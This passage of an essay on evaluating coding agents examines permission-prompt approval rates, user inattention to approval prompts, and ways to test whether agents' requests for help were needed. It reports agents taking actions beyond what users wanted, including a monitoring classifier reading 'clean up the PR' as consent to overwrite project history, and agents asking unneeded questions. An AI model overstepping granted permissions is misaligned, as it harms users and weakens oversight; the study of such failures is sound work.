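Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks of four to eight hours. They complete 35 alone, as in October, complete another 40 with some intervention, and fail the remaining 25. The last two numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the September statement, because people intervened in 40 of the 75 successes. The share of tasks the agents could complete without help would then be between 35%, if all 40 interventions were necessary, and 75%, if none were. OpenAI could narrow this range by rerunning some of the 40 tasks without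 help from the moment the researcher stepped in.

### Approval of permission prompts

Claude Code has traditionally asked the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file. A rule in the product triggers these permission prompts, so a large number of them doesn't mean that the model asks too often.

Users approve almost all of Claude Code's permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max* (2026) reports 97%. Both are Anthropic posts promoting auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous, so users see far fewer prompts.

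A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the prompts were unnecessary, or that people had stopped reading them. At that rate, users refuse 30 of every 1,000 prompts. Assuming all 30 refused commands are bad, there are 30 bad commands in total if users catch every one, but about 220 if they catch only 13.6%.

In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, the text of one approval prompt partway through a coding session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the idea that people stop paying attention. But testers who click quickly would also reach 50 prompts more often, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

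This is fairly strong evidence of inattention, but the rate may not apply to people at work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and a mistake in the test environment couldn't damage anything they owned. Ines would probably look harder at a command that could delete her customer database.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They evidently read some requests, so inattention also isn't the whole explanation. A plan gives them a real choice and appears less often than a command prompt. However, rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants a small change.

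The approval rate also leaves out people who have switched the prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. As users silence the prompts they find most annoying, the approval rate for the remaining prompts could rise or fall without any change in how careful users are.

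Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, asked software practitioners how they decide what to let an agent do. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to check whether the patterns held more widely. Participants said they considered the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. They were most comfortable with limited, low-risk access, and were stricter about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task.

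These criteria are sensible, but they are self-reported, and most of the testers approved a command that should have failed nearly all of them. Time pressure and trust may explain some of the difference, since participants said both affected how closely they looked. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

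Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. Evaluators should be equally careful about labelling requests unnecessary because the user kept approving them. If a user approves 50 commands in a row, the evaluator still has to check whether the user had authorised them before the agent asked. If not, each request was necessary, even if the user approved it without reading it.

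Auto mode's classifier can't settle this question by itself. In an early test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

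### Traces of unneeded requests in logs

A log can still contain signs that a request was probably unnecessary. An evaluator can search for these signs automatically to decide which requests to examine, but each sign can also appear when a request was necessary.

| Trace in the log | Example | Why the request may still have been necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was already in the context | The agent had opened a test file that used pytest | The file was out of date, or other files disagreed |
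| The reply added nothing | Ines wrote "yes, go ahead" | The agent needed her permission, or she might have said no |
| The agent went on as planned | It had written the next command before she replied | Her answer ruled out a serious mistake |
| The agent had already done the same thing itself | It had run another script on staging an hour earlier | Its access had since expired |

Request B, about the test framework, leaves the first three traces. Request C leaves none of them, because the migration's output wasn't in the context, Ines's reply supplied it, and the agent's next step depended on it. The fourth trace is therefore needed to catch requests for work that the agent could have done with its own tools. The 21% of Claude's stops that were for diagnostic information would be a good place to start looking for it.

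An evaluator who relies on the second and third traces also judges a question by the answer it happened to get. If users choose the agent's preferred option nine times out of ten, most of the replies will look useless, but the question may still be worth asking if going ahead without it would have wasted a day's work in the tenth case. The evaluator should look at how often similar questions change what the agent does, and how much those changes matter.

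To find out how reliable the traces are, the evaluator can rerun a random sample of requests with and without the help. The sample should include requests with no trace, so that the evaluator can estimate how many unnecessary requests the traces miss. Requests for permission need a separate check against what the person had already approved.

Suppose a month's log contains 1,000 requests for information, access or labour, of which 200 have at least one trace. The evaluator randomly picks 60 of those 200 and 60 of the other 800. For each request picked, the evaluator reruns the agent from the moment it asked, ten times with the person's original reply and ten times with no reply. The results are invented.

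| | Success with the reply | Success without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with a trace | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Requests without a trace | 90% | 55% | 35 points |

If answering takes time worth 5 points, the average request with a trace wasn't worth making. But one essential request among 59 useless ones would produce an average difference of nearly 2 points, so the evaluator should check whether the failures without help come mainly from a few requests. The 35 points are also an average, so many requests without a trace could still have been unnecessary. The evaluator can retest the requests with the smallest differences, using fresh runs so that the result doesn't depend on chance in the first ten.

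A company has to prepare for these reruns before a session starts, because by the time somebody reads the log, the database will have changed and the password may have expired. It could randomly select 1% of sessions and save the agent's files and running programs each time the agent asks for help. It would need the users' consent, because a rerun uses their private data, and users who consent may differ from those who don't. The reruns would also have to use copies of outside services, so that an agent repeatedly testing a migration doesn't email Ines's customers.
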